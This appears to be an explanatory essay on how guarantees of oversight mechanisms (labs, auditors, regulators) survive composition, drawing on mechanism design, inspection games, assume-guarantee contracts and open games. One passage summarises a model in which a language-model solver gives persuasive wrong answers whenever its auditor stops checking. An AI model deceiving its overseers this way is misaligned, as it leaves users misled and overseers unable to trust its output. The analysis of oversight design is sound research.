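# Combining verified oversight mechanisms into multi-level institutions: which guarantees survive

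## Oversight mechanisms, their guarantees and the ways to combine them

In multi-level oversight, some parties check the conduct of others, and a further party checks the checkers. For example, an auditor examines a company's accounts, and in many countries a public body inspects the auditor's work. Oversight of artificial intelligence may develop the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, calls for an institution that would set standards for the auditors, accredit them and fine them for serious breaches.

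Researchers can often prove something useful about a single oversight mechanism, for instance that a certain fine is large enough to deter a certain offence. But the proof covers only that mechanism. When evaluators check labs, regulators check evaluators and all of them react to one another, the people within the mechanism may face different incentives from those assumed in the proof, so the result may no longer hold.

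### Mechanisms, equilibria and guarantees

Mechanism design is the field that studies such rules. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes it as game theory run in reverse. Game theorists usually predict what self-interested people will do under given rules, while mechanism designers start with the result they want and look for rules that will lead self-interested people to produce it. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 economics prize for laying the field's foundations (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, 2007).

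A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' choices or reports into outcomes, payments or penalties. In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguished the mechanism from the game that people play under it. The mechanism specifies which moves each participant has and what physically happens after each combination of moves. The game adds payoffs, meaning how much each participant likes each result. Legislation can change a mechanism directly, but it can change the payoffs only by changing the mechanism.

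Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because a lone driver who switched to the left would risk a collision. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium for the same reason. So a game can have several equilibria, and the definition doesn't require any of them to be good for the participants.

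A mechanism is incentive compatible if following the prescribed behaviour is each participant's best choice. This is close to Hurwicz's 1972 definition, which *Beyond Hurwicz* (Lancashire, 2026) restates as each agent finding it optimal, given the rules, to act in the way that brings about the intended result. The best choice may still depend on what the others do. A mechanism is strategy-proof, or truthful, if reporting the truth is best for each participant whatever the others do.

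The standard example is the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to you. If the best rival bid is 6, any bid above 6, including an honest bid of 10, wins the item at a price of 6, for a gain of 4. A bid below 6 forfeits that gain. If the best rival bid is 12, an honest bid loses and you pay nothing, while a winning bid would mean paying 12 for something worth 10. Whatever the others bid, you never do worse by bidding what the item is worth to you than by bidding any other amount.

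Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey that compares the Western field with its Soviet and Russian counterpart, gives the condition as an inequality. In lighter notation, let t be a participant's true preferences, t′ any false report of them and s the reports of everyone else. F is the rule that picks the outcome, and u(x, t) is what outcome x is worth to someone with preferences t. A mechanism is strategy-proof when

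u(F(t, s), t) ≥ u(F(t′, s), t) for every t, t′ and s.

A weaker version, which economists call Bayesian, requires the inequality only on average over s, given a known distribution of the others' preferences.

A guarantee is a proved statement about what happens in a mechanism under stated assumptions, and the assumptions deserve as much attention as the statement. Hurwicz denied the common claim that Nash equilibria enforce themselves. The usual argument for that claim is that nobody gains by leaving an equilibrium, but it compares only strategies that the rules permit, and people can also break the rules. He therefore added the illegal strategies to the model, called the result the true game, and said that enforcement succeeds when the illegal strategies in it are less attractive than the legal ones. This is most of the problem in oversight, because skipped inspections and false reports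 are moves that the official rules leave out.

### A lab, an auditor and a regulator

In this example, a lab, an auditor and a regulator each care only about their expected payoff. The lab gains 4 by skipping a safety rule. The auditor can check the lab at a cost of 1. If there is a violation, the check finds it with probability 0.5, and the lab then pays a fine of 10. The regulator reviews the working papers of 20% of audits, chosen at random, and fines the auditor 10 for a skipped audit or a false report. This review covers only what the auditor did or found, so if the auditor checked honestly and missed the violation, the papers are in order and the regulator learns nothing about the lab.

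Models of this kind are inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to work on arms control in the 1960s, with later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The reasoning also comes from law and economics, where Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models.

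The lab guarantee is that a lab does better to comply than to violate, assuming that the audit takes place and the auditor reports what it finds. A lab that complies gets 0, while one that violates gains 4 but has a 0.5 probability of a penalty of 10, so its expected payoff is 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general condition that a firm complies only if compliance costs less than the detection probability times what detection would cost the firm. Here compliance costs 4 and the expected fine is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the condition holds by a small margin. In an example from the same work, an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time, so the chance of catching a given deficient control is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32. If the detection probability here were 0.32 instead of 0.5, the lab would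 expect to gain 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 from violating, and the guarantee would fail unless the fine were raised above 12.5.

If the regulator does its job and the auditor cannot tell in advance which papers the regulator will read, the auditor's best choice is to check and report honestly. This is the auditor guarantee. Skipping the check saves 1 but brings a fine of 10 with probability 0.2, an expected cost of 2, so the auditor ends up 1 worse off on average. An auditor who does the check and then files a false report has already spent the 1, gains nothing by lying (so long as the lab cannot pay for the lie) and again expects to lose 2.

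The auditor loses 1 by skipping whether or not the lab complies. This makes the auditor guarantee more robust than the lab guarantee, because the lab's payoff depends heavily on what the auditor does. Neither calculation gives the regulator a reason to read anything.

Re-reading an audit's papers, as the recheck in the example does, is also a fairly weak form of supervision, because it cannot reveal a violation that the original auditor honestly missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that inspectors might have a separate auditor repeat the audit with equivalent access. The second auditor could find such a violation by examining the lab itself.

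### Three ways to join components

A component is a single mechanism analysed and verified on its own before being joined to others. Composition joins components so that the outcome of one affects the choices or payoffs in another.

Components can be arranged in sequence, so that the outcome of one becomes the input of the next. For example, a lab tests a model for dangerous abilities, and the test report goes to a committee that decides on release. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005) gives the example of a bill, which goes from a committee through two houses to the chief executive. Passage by one house may have little value unless the bill also gets through the remaining stages. A sequence also gives participants more possible strategies. In the model Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) use in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, a participant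 can base an action at a later stage on everything that happened at earlier ones, so a strategy becomes a plan for every possible history. Someone analyzing a single stage by itself doesn't have to consider such plans.

Components can also run side by side, with the same participants acting in several at once, as when two national regulators each demand reports from one lab. In the model of Syrgkanis and Tardos, a participant's payoff is then v(x₁, …, xₘ) − (p₁ + … + pₘ), where x₁ to xₘ are the outcomes of the m mechanisms and p₁ to pₘ the payments. The value v need not be a sum of separate values for each outcome, because what a participant wants from one mechanism may depend on what they got from another. This dependence causes much of the trouble with side-by-side mechanisms.

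One component can also supervise another, as the regulator's recheck supervises the audit. The regulator receives information about the auditor's conduct and imposes penalties that change the auditor's payoffs in the audit. *Networks of Adjacent Action Situations in Polycentric Governance* (McGinnis, 2011) uses a broader notion, adjacency, which includes supervision. Two situations are adjacent when outcomes in one help determine the rules of the other.

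*Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) uses sequential and parallel joining plus two other operations. Substitution puts a whole game into a placeholder inside another, and branching uses an earlier decision to select the next game. The paper has no separate operation for supervision and instead builds a monitor from ordinary connections, so that the monitor's decision to work or shirk affects the payoffs of the people below. Supervision still deserves its own name in a discussion of guarantees, because it is the only one of the three joins whose purpose is to make another mechanism's guarantee hold.

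### Why a whole can behave unlike its parts

Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets A 1 more either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each.

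Each player can be treated as a component with a verified property, which is that it picks whatever is best for itself. Two such players together do not pick what is best for the pair. They collect 2 in total, whereas a single decision-maker controlling both moves would choose cooperation and collect 4. Ghani and colleagues call such results emergent effects, and developed open games, which are games with inputs and outputs left unconnected, to compute them.

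Repeating the game joins identical copies of it in sequence, and the result depends on whether there is a known last round. If the players know the number of rounds, Ostrom explains, most game theorists predict the same result as in a single game. Nobody cooperates in the last round, so the players have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If there is no known last round, full cooperation becomes a possible equilibrium, though only one of many.

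Combining mechanisms can also help. Frey and colleagues modelled irrigation in Nepal, where farmers upstream can leave those downstream short of water. With three farmers and no monitor, a farmer who opens the gate slightly gets 2 but could get 5 by flooding the field, and flooding by all three is an equilibrium. When the researchers added a monitor who may work or shirk, with a pay rate of 0.2 and a punishment rate of 0.7, restraint by all the farmers and honest work by the monitor became an equilibrium. The last farmer, for example, would drop from 1.6 to 0.5 by flooding. The researchers also tried various additions one at a time and found that only a combination could sustain equal sharing. The model is simple and covers a single season, but it shows that composition does not always destroy good behaviour.

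### What can happen to a guarantee

When a component joins others, its guarantee can meet one of four fates.

Combining mechanisms sometimes preserves their guarantees. If two unrelated labs each have their own auditor and their own fines, the lab guarantee holds for both, because neither lab's calculation uses a number from the other's. Such cases are uninteresting, and probably rare among overseers who share staff, methods or clients.

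More often, the guarantee survives only under a condition. The lab guarantee assumes that the lab is audited honestly. When the auditor is free to skip the work, the guarantee holds only if the auditor has sufficient reason to do it, which the regulator's fine is meant to provide.

Combining mechanisms may also weaken a guarantee by a known amount, which a designer can plan around. Syrgkanis and Tardos proved bounds of this type for mechanisms they call smooth, which meet an inequality that limits how much total value an equilibrium can waste. A single first-price auction guarantees at least about 63% of the greatest possible total value. When these auctions run in sequence and bidders care only about the best item they win, the guaranteed share falls to about 32%, however many auctions there are.

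Mechanisms can also lose a guarantee when they are combined. Suppose two identical licences are sold in simultaneous second-price auctions. One licence is worth 10 to you, a second is worth nothing, and the best rival bid in each auction is 6. If you bid your honest 10 in both, you win both, pay 12 and lose 2. If you bid 10 in only one, you gain 4. Each auction is still strategy-proof for a bidder who takes part in it alone, but bidding honestly in both is a mistake. Syrgkanis and Tardos make the general point that the global mechanism is no longer truthful even if each part is.

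Agarwal and colleagues provide a case from oversight proper. Their model has a solver, which answers prompts and is tempted to give persuasive wrong answers, and an auditor, which earns a reward for each catch and pays a cost for each audit. Hold the audit rate fixed and a large enough penalty deters the solver. But let the auditor respond to its own rewards, and the deterrence undermines itself: once the solver behaves, auditing is pure cost, so the auditor stops, and then the solver has no reason to behave. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium both sides randomise, with

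- probability that the solver behaves = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + charge for a false alarm)
- probability of an audit = solver's temptation / (solver's normal reward − its payoff when caught).

The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Suppose the auditor gains 5 for each catch, loses 1 for each audit and has no penalty for false alarms. The solver then behaves 80% of the time. If the gap between the solver's normal reward and its payoff when caught doubles, the auditor audits half as often and the solver still behaves 80% of the time. Stiffer penalties are guaranteed to reduce misconduct when the audit rate is fixed, but not when the auditor can adjust it. Agarwal and colleagues address this by changing the rewards of both sides during training. The auditor in the running example avoids the problem because its fine depends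 on whether it did the work, and it earns nothing for catching somebody.

### Where the question comes from

Hurwicz took his title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards. If first-level guardians need second-level guardians, the second level needs a third, and so on without end, but Hurwicz remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available." He did not think the regress was fatal, because voters who can throw out a corrupt supervisor may serve as the top level, and guards may also watch one another in a circle. Lancashire recounts that Hurwicz had already argued in 1972 that incentive compatibility needs an outside authority to punish deviations wherever participants can mislead others about their preferences. The running example relies on such an authority, a regulator assumed to be honest and diligent.

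Ostrom came to linked mechanisms through fieldwork. Her unit of analysis was the action situation, a looser concept than a game, in which people with set positions, information and options interact. She held that these situations rarely exist independently of one another, and she arranged them in levels. Operational rules govern daily conduct, collective-choice rules govern how people change the operational rules, and constitutional rules govern who may take part in those changes. She noted that a theorist analysing one level has to treat its rules as temporarily fixed. Anyone who proves a guarantee about a single component similarly treats everything outside it as fixed. McGinnis later complained that scholars who use her framework too often identify only one situation per level, although several usually operate at once on the same level and may affect each other directly.

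Syrgkanis and Tardos studied mathematically which properties of local mechanisms guarantee efficiency in the market as a whole. On eBay or an advertising exchange, different sellers run different auctions, and nobody is in a position to merge them into one. The revelation principle, the usual tool of mechanism design, is of little use there. It lets a designer replace a mechanism that people play strategically with one in which they report truthfully and the designer plays the strategy for them, but this requires one designer to control the whole market. Auditors and regulators who answer to different authorities also run separate mechanisms that no single designer controls.

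Syrgkanis and Tardos's result concerns total value, not honest reporting. Novikov lists twenty open problems, including the question of which conditions preserve incentive compatibility and strategy-proofness when several mechanisms are combined into one.

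## The assumptions each level makes about the others

The lab guarantee in the running example depends on the auditor, and the auditor guarantee depends on the regulator. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers face similar dependencies because they buy subsystems from suppliers who work separately, and each supplier makes assumptions about the rest of the machine. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, note that designers often leave these assumptions hidden, so nobody can compare them with what the other parts do. They write that redesigns recurrently result from missing information about how often parts fail and how they might interfere with each other through shared resources. They reproduce market data from 2008 in which 63% of automotive tasks in integration, testing and verification ran late. They recommend writing each component's assumptions into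 its specification.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, treat both as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one possible course of events. An environment is acceptable if all its possible behaviours are in A. A component fulfils the contract if every behaviour that can occur when it runs in an acceptable environment is in G. The contract places no requirements on the component in other environments.

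Since G has no force where A fails, engineers usually put a contract into a standard form by adding to G every behaviour outside A. "The lab complies" becomes "the lab complies, or nobody audited it". For two contracts in this form, the rule for joining them is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

where ∩ means "both", ∪ means "at least one" and ¬ means "everything outside". The whole guarantees what both parts guarantee. It also assumes what both parts assume, except that it need not exclude behaviours that would break one of the guarantees, because components that keep their contracts never produce them. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, present the second line as the answer to a question: what is the weakest assumption that, together with each component's guarantee, gives the other component everything it assumes? The rule extends to any finite number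 of contracts, and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses it in that form for networks of controllers.

### The audit guarantees as contracts

In the running example, let R mean that the regulator carries out its random reviews and imposes its fines, H that the auditor checks the lab and reports honestly, and C that the lab complies.

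| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | H | C |
| Auditor | R | H |

In standard form the guarantees are "C or not H" and "H or not R". Together they mean that if the regulator does its job, the auditor checks and the lab complies. The second line of the rule gives the assumption "R, or else H without C". "H without C" describes a lab that violates although an honest auditor is checking it, which a lab that keeps its contract never does. The auditor's guarantee has therefore discharged the lab's assumption, and the only remaining assumption about the outside world is the auditor's own, R.

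The algebra also has an operation called the quotient, which Incer and colleagues describe. It takes a target and an existing component and returns the contract that the missing part must fulfil. If the target is that the lab complies in any surroundings, and the existing component is the lab, the missing part must guarantee H. If the target is H and the existing component is the auditor, the missing part must guarantee R. These steps reproduce the regress of guardians that Hurwicz described, which stops only when somebody supplies a component that guarantees R and assumes nothing further.

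One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Incer and colleagues note that replacing a component's contract with a refinement never weakens the joined contract, which is why suppliers can work independently. An auditor who would check honestly even without review could therefore replace the present auditor, and the lab guarantee would still hold.

But a contract's usefulness depends on how detailed it is. If audits caught only 32% of violations, as in the earlier variation, the lab would gain by violating even with a completely honest auditor. H therefore has to include a detection rate, the kind of failure information that Benveniste and colleagues found missing between manufacturers and suppliers.

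### When each level relies on the other

The assumptions so far have all been about higher levels, but higher levels often make assumptions about lower ones too. The lab relies on the auditor to report accurately, and the auditor relies on the lab to keep accurate records. Showing that each keeps its promise if the other does is not enough to show that both keep their promises.

If each component guarantees a property only by assuming the other's guarantee, it is generally a fallacy to conclude that the properties hold. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives about the smallest possible counterexample. Two components can behave in any way, and each promises "p, provided that p". Every component fulfils this promise, so both promises hold even if p is false. Similarly, two inspectors could each certify a set of accounts by relying on the other's certificate, even though the accounts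 are wrong.

But some circular arguments are valid. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) compares two cases that use the same pair of programs. Two variables, c and d, start at 0. The first program controls c and repeatedly copies d into it, while the second controls d and repeatedly copies c into it.

Suppose the first program guarantees that c will always be 0 if d always is, and the second guarantees that d will always be 0 if c always is. Both guarantees hold, and c and d do stay at 0. Now suppose the first program guarantees instead that c will eventually equal 1 if d does, and the second that d will eventually equal 1 if c does. Both guarantees hold again, but the conclusion that c and d will eventually equal 1 is false, because each program waits for the other and both variables stay at 0 forever.

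Safety properties have the form "nothing bad happens". A program that violates one, such as "always 0", does so at a definite moment. Liveness properties have the form "something good eventually happens". There is no moment at which a program violates "eventually 1", because the 1 might still come later. Abadi and Lamport call violations of liveness properties "sins of omission".

For safety properties, the circular argument works by induction over time. It requires that if a component's assumption has held through step n, its guarantee holds through step n + 1. Both guarantees hold at the first step, since no assumption has been broken yet. If both have held through step n, then each component's assumption has too, so both guarantees must hold through step n + 1, and so on for every later step. So no step can be the first at which a guarantee is broken. The argument does not work for "eventually"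 guarantees because they are never broken at a particular step.

*A Logical View of Composition* (Abadi and Plotkin, 1993) adds the condition that the two promises must concern separate components. In its example, only the first process can change the number x₁ and only the second can change x₂. Each promises never to decrease its own number as long as the other has not decreased, so neither number ever decreases. The two inspectors fail this condition because neither controls the accuracy of the accounts.

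Misra and Chandy's *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981) gave a proof method for processes that communicate only through messages. Abadi and Lamport credit them with the first theorem they know of that could handle such circular assumptions. Abadi and Lamport's own theorem covers any number of components. Roughly, it requires showing that all the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply both each component's assumption and the desired result. In practice the assumptions have to be safety properties. When Abadi and Lamport's paper appeared, they had applied the theorem only to toy examples.

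Oversight rules contain many promises to act eventually, with no deadline. Suppose an auditor will escalate a concern once the regulator opens an inquiry, and the regulator will open an inquiry once the auditor escalates. Both can keep these promises by doing nothing. A 30-day deadline helps because any breach then occurs on a particular day, which makes each promise a safety property. The one-step rule then requires the auditor to have escalated by day 30 even if the regulator has done nothing by day 29. An auditor who only waits now breaks the contract, and a reviewer can detect this by examining the auditor alone.

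The theorem is also difficult to apply to institutions because one level may be able to predict another's failure. In earlier work, Abadi and Lamport wrote contracts as plain implications, which allowed a component to break its guarantee first, as long as its environment broke the assumption later. They argue that no real component can exploit this loophole, because it would have to predict that its environment would fail. That is reasonable for circuits, but a lab can predict fairly well whether its auditor will turn up, and will act accordingly.

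### A circular version of the audit example

Suppose the regulator stops reviewing random papers and instead reviews an audit only after a violation is discovered some other way, such as through an accident or a whistleblower. This happens for one violation in five. The regulator then fines the auditor 10 if the auditor skipped the check, but nothing if the auditor checked and missed the violation. As before, the lab pays 10 only if the audit finds the violation, which happens with probability 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that an auditor who checks always reports honestly.

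The expected payoffs, with the lab's first, are:

| | Auditor checks | Auditor skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Lab violates | −1, −1 | 4, −2 |

If the auditor checks, the lab does better by complying (0) than by violating (−1). If the lab violates, the auditor does better by checking (−1) than by skipping (−2). Both conditional guarantees are therefore true. But when the lab complies, the auditor gains 1 by skipping, and when the auditor skips, the lab gains 4 by violating. In every cell of the table, one of the two would do better by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium (an equilibrium in fixed choices).

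There is one in which both randomise. Let a be the probability of a check and v the probability of a violation. The lab is willing to randomise only if violating and complying pay the same:

4 − 5a = 0, so a = 0.8.

The auditor is willing to randomise only if checking and skipping cost the same:

1 = 0.2 × 10 × v, so v = 0.5.

The auditor checks in 80% of periods, and a check catches a violation half the time, so the audit catches 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of violations. The lab violates in half of all periods, so the audit misses a violation in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all periods.

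In the original example the lab never violated, because the regulator punished skipped checks whether or not the lab had behaved.

Raising the auditor's fine to 50 would cut violations to 10%, because v = 1/(0.2 × 50), but no finite fine would eliminate them. Doubling the lab's fine does not improve compliance, as in the model of Agarwal and colleagues. The lab's contract becomes stronger, since the lab would comply whenever the audit probability exceeded 0.4, but the auditor responds by checking only 40% of the time, and the lab still violates half the time.

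The joining rule exposes the problem. The lab assumes a check and guarantees compliance, while the auditor assumes a violation and guarantees a check. Converting both contracts to standard form and joining them produces a contract that guarantees compliance on the assumption that the lab violates. This contract is formally correct but useless, because no course of events satisfies both its assumption and its guarantee.

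Induction over time doesn't make the two guarantees support each other, because the auditor assumes the opposite of what the lab guarantees. The timing also fails the one-step rule. A lab would satisfy that rule if it complied for as long as the auditor had checked in the past, but under these payoffs it has no reason to do so. If it expects no check today, it gains 4 by violating, whatever the auditor did yesterday.

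### Loops and the small-gain theorem

Control engineers also join systems in loops, and they have a numerical test for when this is safe. Each system turns an input signal into an output signal. Its gain is the smallest number g such that the output is never more than g times as large as the input, where a signal's size could be, for example, its highest peak. A system is stable in this sense if its gain is finite.

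Suppose two systems with gains g₁ and g₂ feed each other, and a disturbance of size u enters from outside at the first system's input. Let e be the size of the total signal arriving there. It consists of the disturbance and whatever has come back round the loop, so

e ≤ u + g₁g₂e.

If g₁g₂ is less than 1, rearranging gives

e ≤ u / (1 − g₁g₂),

and a limited disturbance has a limited effect. This is the small-gain theorem: two stable systems joined in a loop stay stable if the product of their gains is below 1. (A full proof applies the inequality to the signals up to each moment in turn, so that e is known to be finite before anyone rearranges it.)

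In a hypothetical loop that meets the condition, an evaluator raises alarms about AI models and a regulator responds by demanding more testing. Each extra alarm produces 0.8 extra demands, and each extra demand produces 0.5 extra alarms the next month, so the product is 0.4. A one-off burst of 10 alarms leads to 4 more the next month, then 1.6, then 0.64, and the total never reaches 17.

If each alarm produces 1.5 demands and each demand produces 0.8 alarms, each round multiplies the number of alarms by 1.2. The burst of 10 alarms leads to 12, then 14.4, then about 17.3, and the numbers grow without limit. Neither office is unstable by itself, since each responds to a limited input with a limited output.

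The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the regulator pushes in the other direction, setting the evaluator a target 1.2 alarms below normal for every alarm above normal, and the evaluator moves halfway towards its target each month. Moving halfway never amplifies anything and has a gain of 1, so the product is again 1.2 and the theorem does not guarantee stability. Yet after a month, 10 alarms above normal become 1 below, halfway between +10 and the target of −12. A month later the figure is 0.1 above, and the disturbance dies away. The theorem uses only the sizes of reactions, but stability can also depend on their direction and timing.

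The lab and auditor in the circular example fail the test badly. As the audit probability rises past 0.8, the lab's best choice jumps from violating to complying, so a tiny change in the probability produces the largest possible change in the lab's choice. Parties who adjusted gradually might pass. If the product of their sensitivities to each other stayed below 1, they would have exactly one equilibrium and would approach it by taking turns to adjust. The theorem wouldn't show that this equilibrium was good, since two overseers can reach a stable equilibrium in which both do very little.

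### Security in every environment

Contracts and gains both require some knowledge of the environment. In cryptography, the universal composability framework that Ran Canetti introduced in 2001 is stricter. It defines a protocol as secure only if it is secure in every environment.

The definition starts from an ideal version of the task, carried out by an imaginary party that everyone can trust. In a sealed-bid auction, this party would collect the bids in private and announce only the winner and the price. The real protocol has to do the same job through messages between bidders who may be dishonest. It is secure if, for every attacker on the real protocol, there is an attacker on the ideal version, called a simulator, such that no environment can distinguish the two situations except with negligible probability. The environment represents everything else running at the time. It supplies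 the inputs, receives the outputs and may communicate with the attacker throughout.

Composition follows almost directly from the definition. Suppose a larger system uses the ideal auction as one of its steps, and its designers replace that step with the real protocol. If the replacement made a noticeable difference, the larger system and its users would together be an environment that can tell the real protocol from the ideal one, which the definition rules out. In the language of contracts, the protocol's security guarantee requires no assumptions about the other programs around it, so there are none to discharge. Open games also take every context into account, but a player's best choice may change from one context to the next, whereas a universally composable protocol must stay secure in all of them.

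The definition is so strong that, for many tasks between two distrustful parties, no protocol meets it unless the parties share a trusted starting point, such as a random string that neither of them chose. One such task is committing to a value now and revealing it later. The definition also covers attackers who would spend any amount to achieve nothing of value. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) mentions the criticism that such definitions are too pessimistic because they ignore what attackers want.

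Rational protocol design is a game in which a designer chooses a protocol and an attacker, after seeing it, chooses an attack. The attacker earns points for each breach of privacy or correctness and loses points for each participant it corrupts. The designer loses whatever the attacker gains. A protocol is secure in this sense if no attack earns more points than it would against the ideal version of the task.

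Security against a rational attacker is sometimes possible where ordinary security is not. Suppose ten parties want to compute something from their private data, corrupting each party costs the attacker 1, and a breach of privacy is worth 4. Garay and colleagues describe a protocol that keeps the data private while a majority is honest, and gives correct results even when a majority is corrupt. Breaching privacy requires corrupting at least five parties, which costs more than the breach is worth, so a rational attacker corrupts nobody.

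The framework also has a composition theorem. A designer can analyse a protocol as if it had an ideal component, such as a perfectly secure channel, and then replace that component with a real subroutine. If the subroutine is secure in the ordinary cryptographic sense, the attacker's best payoff does not noticeably increase. If it is secure only against rational attackers, Garay and colleagues can prove only an upper bound on the designer's loss. The weaker result makes sense, because an attack that brings no net gain against the subroutine alone may become worthwhile once the subroutine protects something more valuable.

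Even the stronger theorem covers only the replacement of one part by another that does the same job. Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* that it does not address how strategic behaviour combines across protocols. This matters because people can use one blockchain protocol to profit from another, for example by bribing those who process transactions to hold back a payment. Avarikioti and colleagues look for conditions under which protocols can be joined without creating such opportunities.

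The limitation comes from the game's setup, in which the designer moves once, the attacker responds, and every participant the attacker has not corrupted follows the protocol. The audit example has no such participants. The lab and the auditor each pursue their own payoff, and what each wants to do depends on what it expects the other to do. Swapping in a better audit procedure is subroutine replacement, and a theorem of this kind could cover it if the auditor were sure to carry the procedure out. But replacing the procedure doesn't establish that the auditor has an incentive to carry it out.

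## Open games: computing the incentives of a whole from its parts

The lab's assume-guarantee contract covers only what the lab does when an honest auditor checks it. Anyone who wants to join the lab to a different auditor also needs to know what it does in other cases. An open game therefore includes a rule that gives the component's best choices under every set of incentives the rest of the system might create.

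### What an open game contains

An open game has four connections to its surroundings. X is the set of things its players may observe before they act, and Y is the set of moves they can pass on. R is the set of results that may come back to them, usually payoffs. S is the set of values that go back to whoever acted earlier. Tan (2022) describes these values in *Institutions under composition* as utility that the game generates for previous games.

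Moves travel forward in time, while payoffs travel backward. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) explains the backward direction as counterfactual reasoning, in which a player works out before acting how the environment might react to each possible move and what payoff would follow.

In the running example, the lab observes nothing before it acts, so X has only one element. Y is {comply, violate} and R is the set of real numbers. Nobody acted before the lab, so S also has only one element.

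Given these connections, Ghani and colleagues define an open game by four ingredients:

- **Strategies (Σ).** A strategy assigns a move to each possible observation. The lab has two strategies, comply and violate. If it sometimes received advance notice of an audit, it would have four, including "comply only after a notice".
- **The play function (P).** P(σ, x) is the move that strategy σ produces after observation x. For the lab, this is simply the move it chose.
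- **The coplay function (C).** C(σ, x, r) is the value that goes back to earlier players when result r arrives. Ghani and colleagues give the example of handing a friend money to buy champagne, where the friend's coplay is the bottle you get back. The lab's coplay is trivial.
- **The best-response function (B).** For each context, B gives the pairs (σ, σ′) in which σ′ is a best response when everyone else in the component plays according to σ.

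A context is a pair (x, k), where x is what has happened so far and k is a function that gives the result each move would bring. Everything that happens later, such as audits, fines and appeals, goes into k. A strategy is an equilibrium in a context if it is a best response to itself. For a single decision-maker, this means picking a move with the highest value of k.

The auditor's conduct determines which of two contexts the lab faces:

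| | k(comply) | k(violate) | Lab's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | 0 | 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1 | Comply |
| Auditor skips | 0 | 4 | Violate |

The lab is the same open game in both rows, with the same moves, strategies and rule of choosing the higher payoff, but its best move changes. An analyst who studied the lab with a diligent auditor and recorded only that "the lab complies" would have to start again if the auditor changed, while one who kept the whole function B could look up the new answer. Composition therefore requires the full map from contexts to best responses, not just the equilibrium found in one context.

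### Joining components side by side

Suppose the lab and the auditor move at the same time. A joint strategy is a pair of strategies, and the two play functions work separately. The joint context k turns a pair of moves into a pair of payoffs, but each component needs a context of its own. Ghani and colleagues obtain it by holding the other component's move fixed:

k₁(y₁) = first entry of k(y₁, P₂(σ₂, x₂))

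k₂(y₂) = second entry of k(P₁(σ₁, x₁), y₂)

A new pair of strategies is a best response to the old pair if each new strategy is a best response in its own context. With the regulator reviewing a random fifth of all audits, the joint context is this table (the lab's payoff first):

| | Auditor checks | Auditor skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab complies | 0, −1 | 0, −2 |
| Lab violates | −1, −1 | 4, −2 |

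If the auditor checks, the lab's context is the left column, with payoffs of 0 and −1, so it complies. If the lab complies, the auditor's context is the top row, with payoffs of −1 and −2, so it checks. Each choice is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

If the regulator is removed, the auditor's payoff from skipping rises from −2 to 0, so it skips. The lab's context becomes the right column, and the lab violates. Removing the regulator changes the lab's behavior through the auditor's choice, even though the lab never dealt with the regulator.

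### Joining components in sequence

In a sequence, the coplay function carries payoffs back through the later stage to the earlier one. Let G be the lab and H an audit stage that follows it. H takes the lab's conduct as an input because the result of a check depends on it. The auditor has to decide whether to check without knowing what the lab did, so the auditor's only strategies are "check" and "skip".

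H outputs a file that records whether the auditor did the check and the probability of finding a violation. Using expected values avoids random events, which the original theory leaves out. The context k describes what happens after the audit. It converts the file into expected fines. The lab's fine is 10 times the probability of a finding, and the auditor's fine is 2 if the auditor did no check. The coplay function of H subtracts the lab's fine from what the lab gained by its conduct and returns the difference to the lab.

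If the lab plays σ and the auditor plays τ, the joint play function is P_H(τ, P_G(σ, x)), meaning that the lab's move feeds the audit. The auditor can use k directly, but the lab needs a context that includes the audit:

k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y)))

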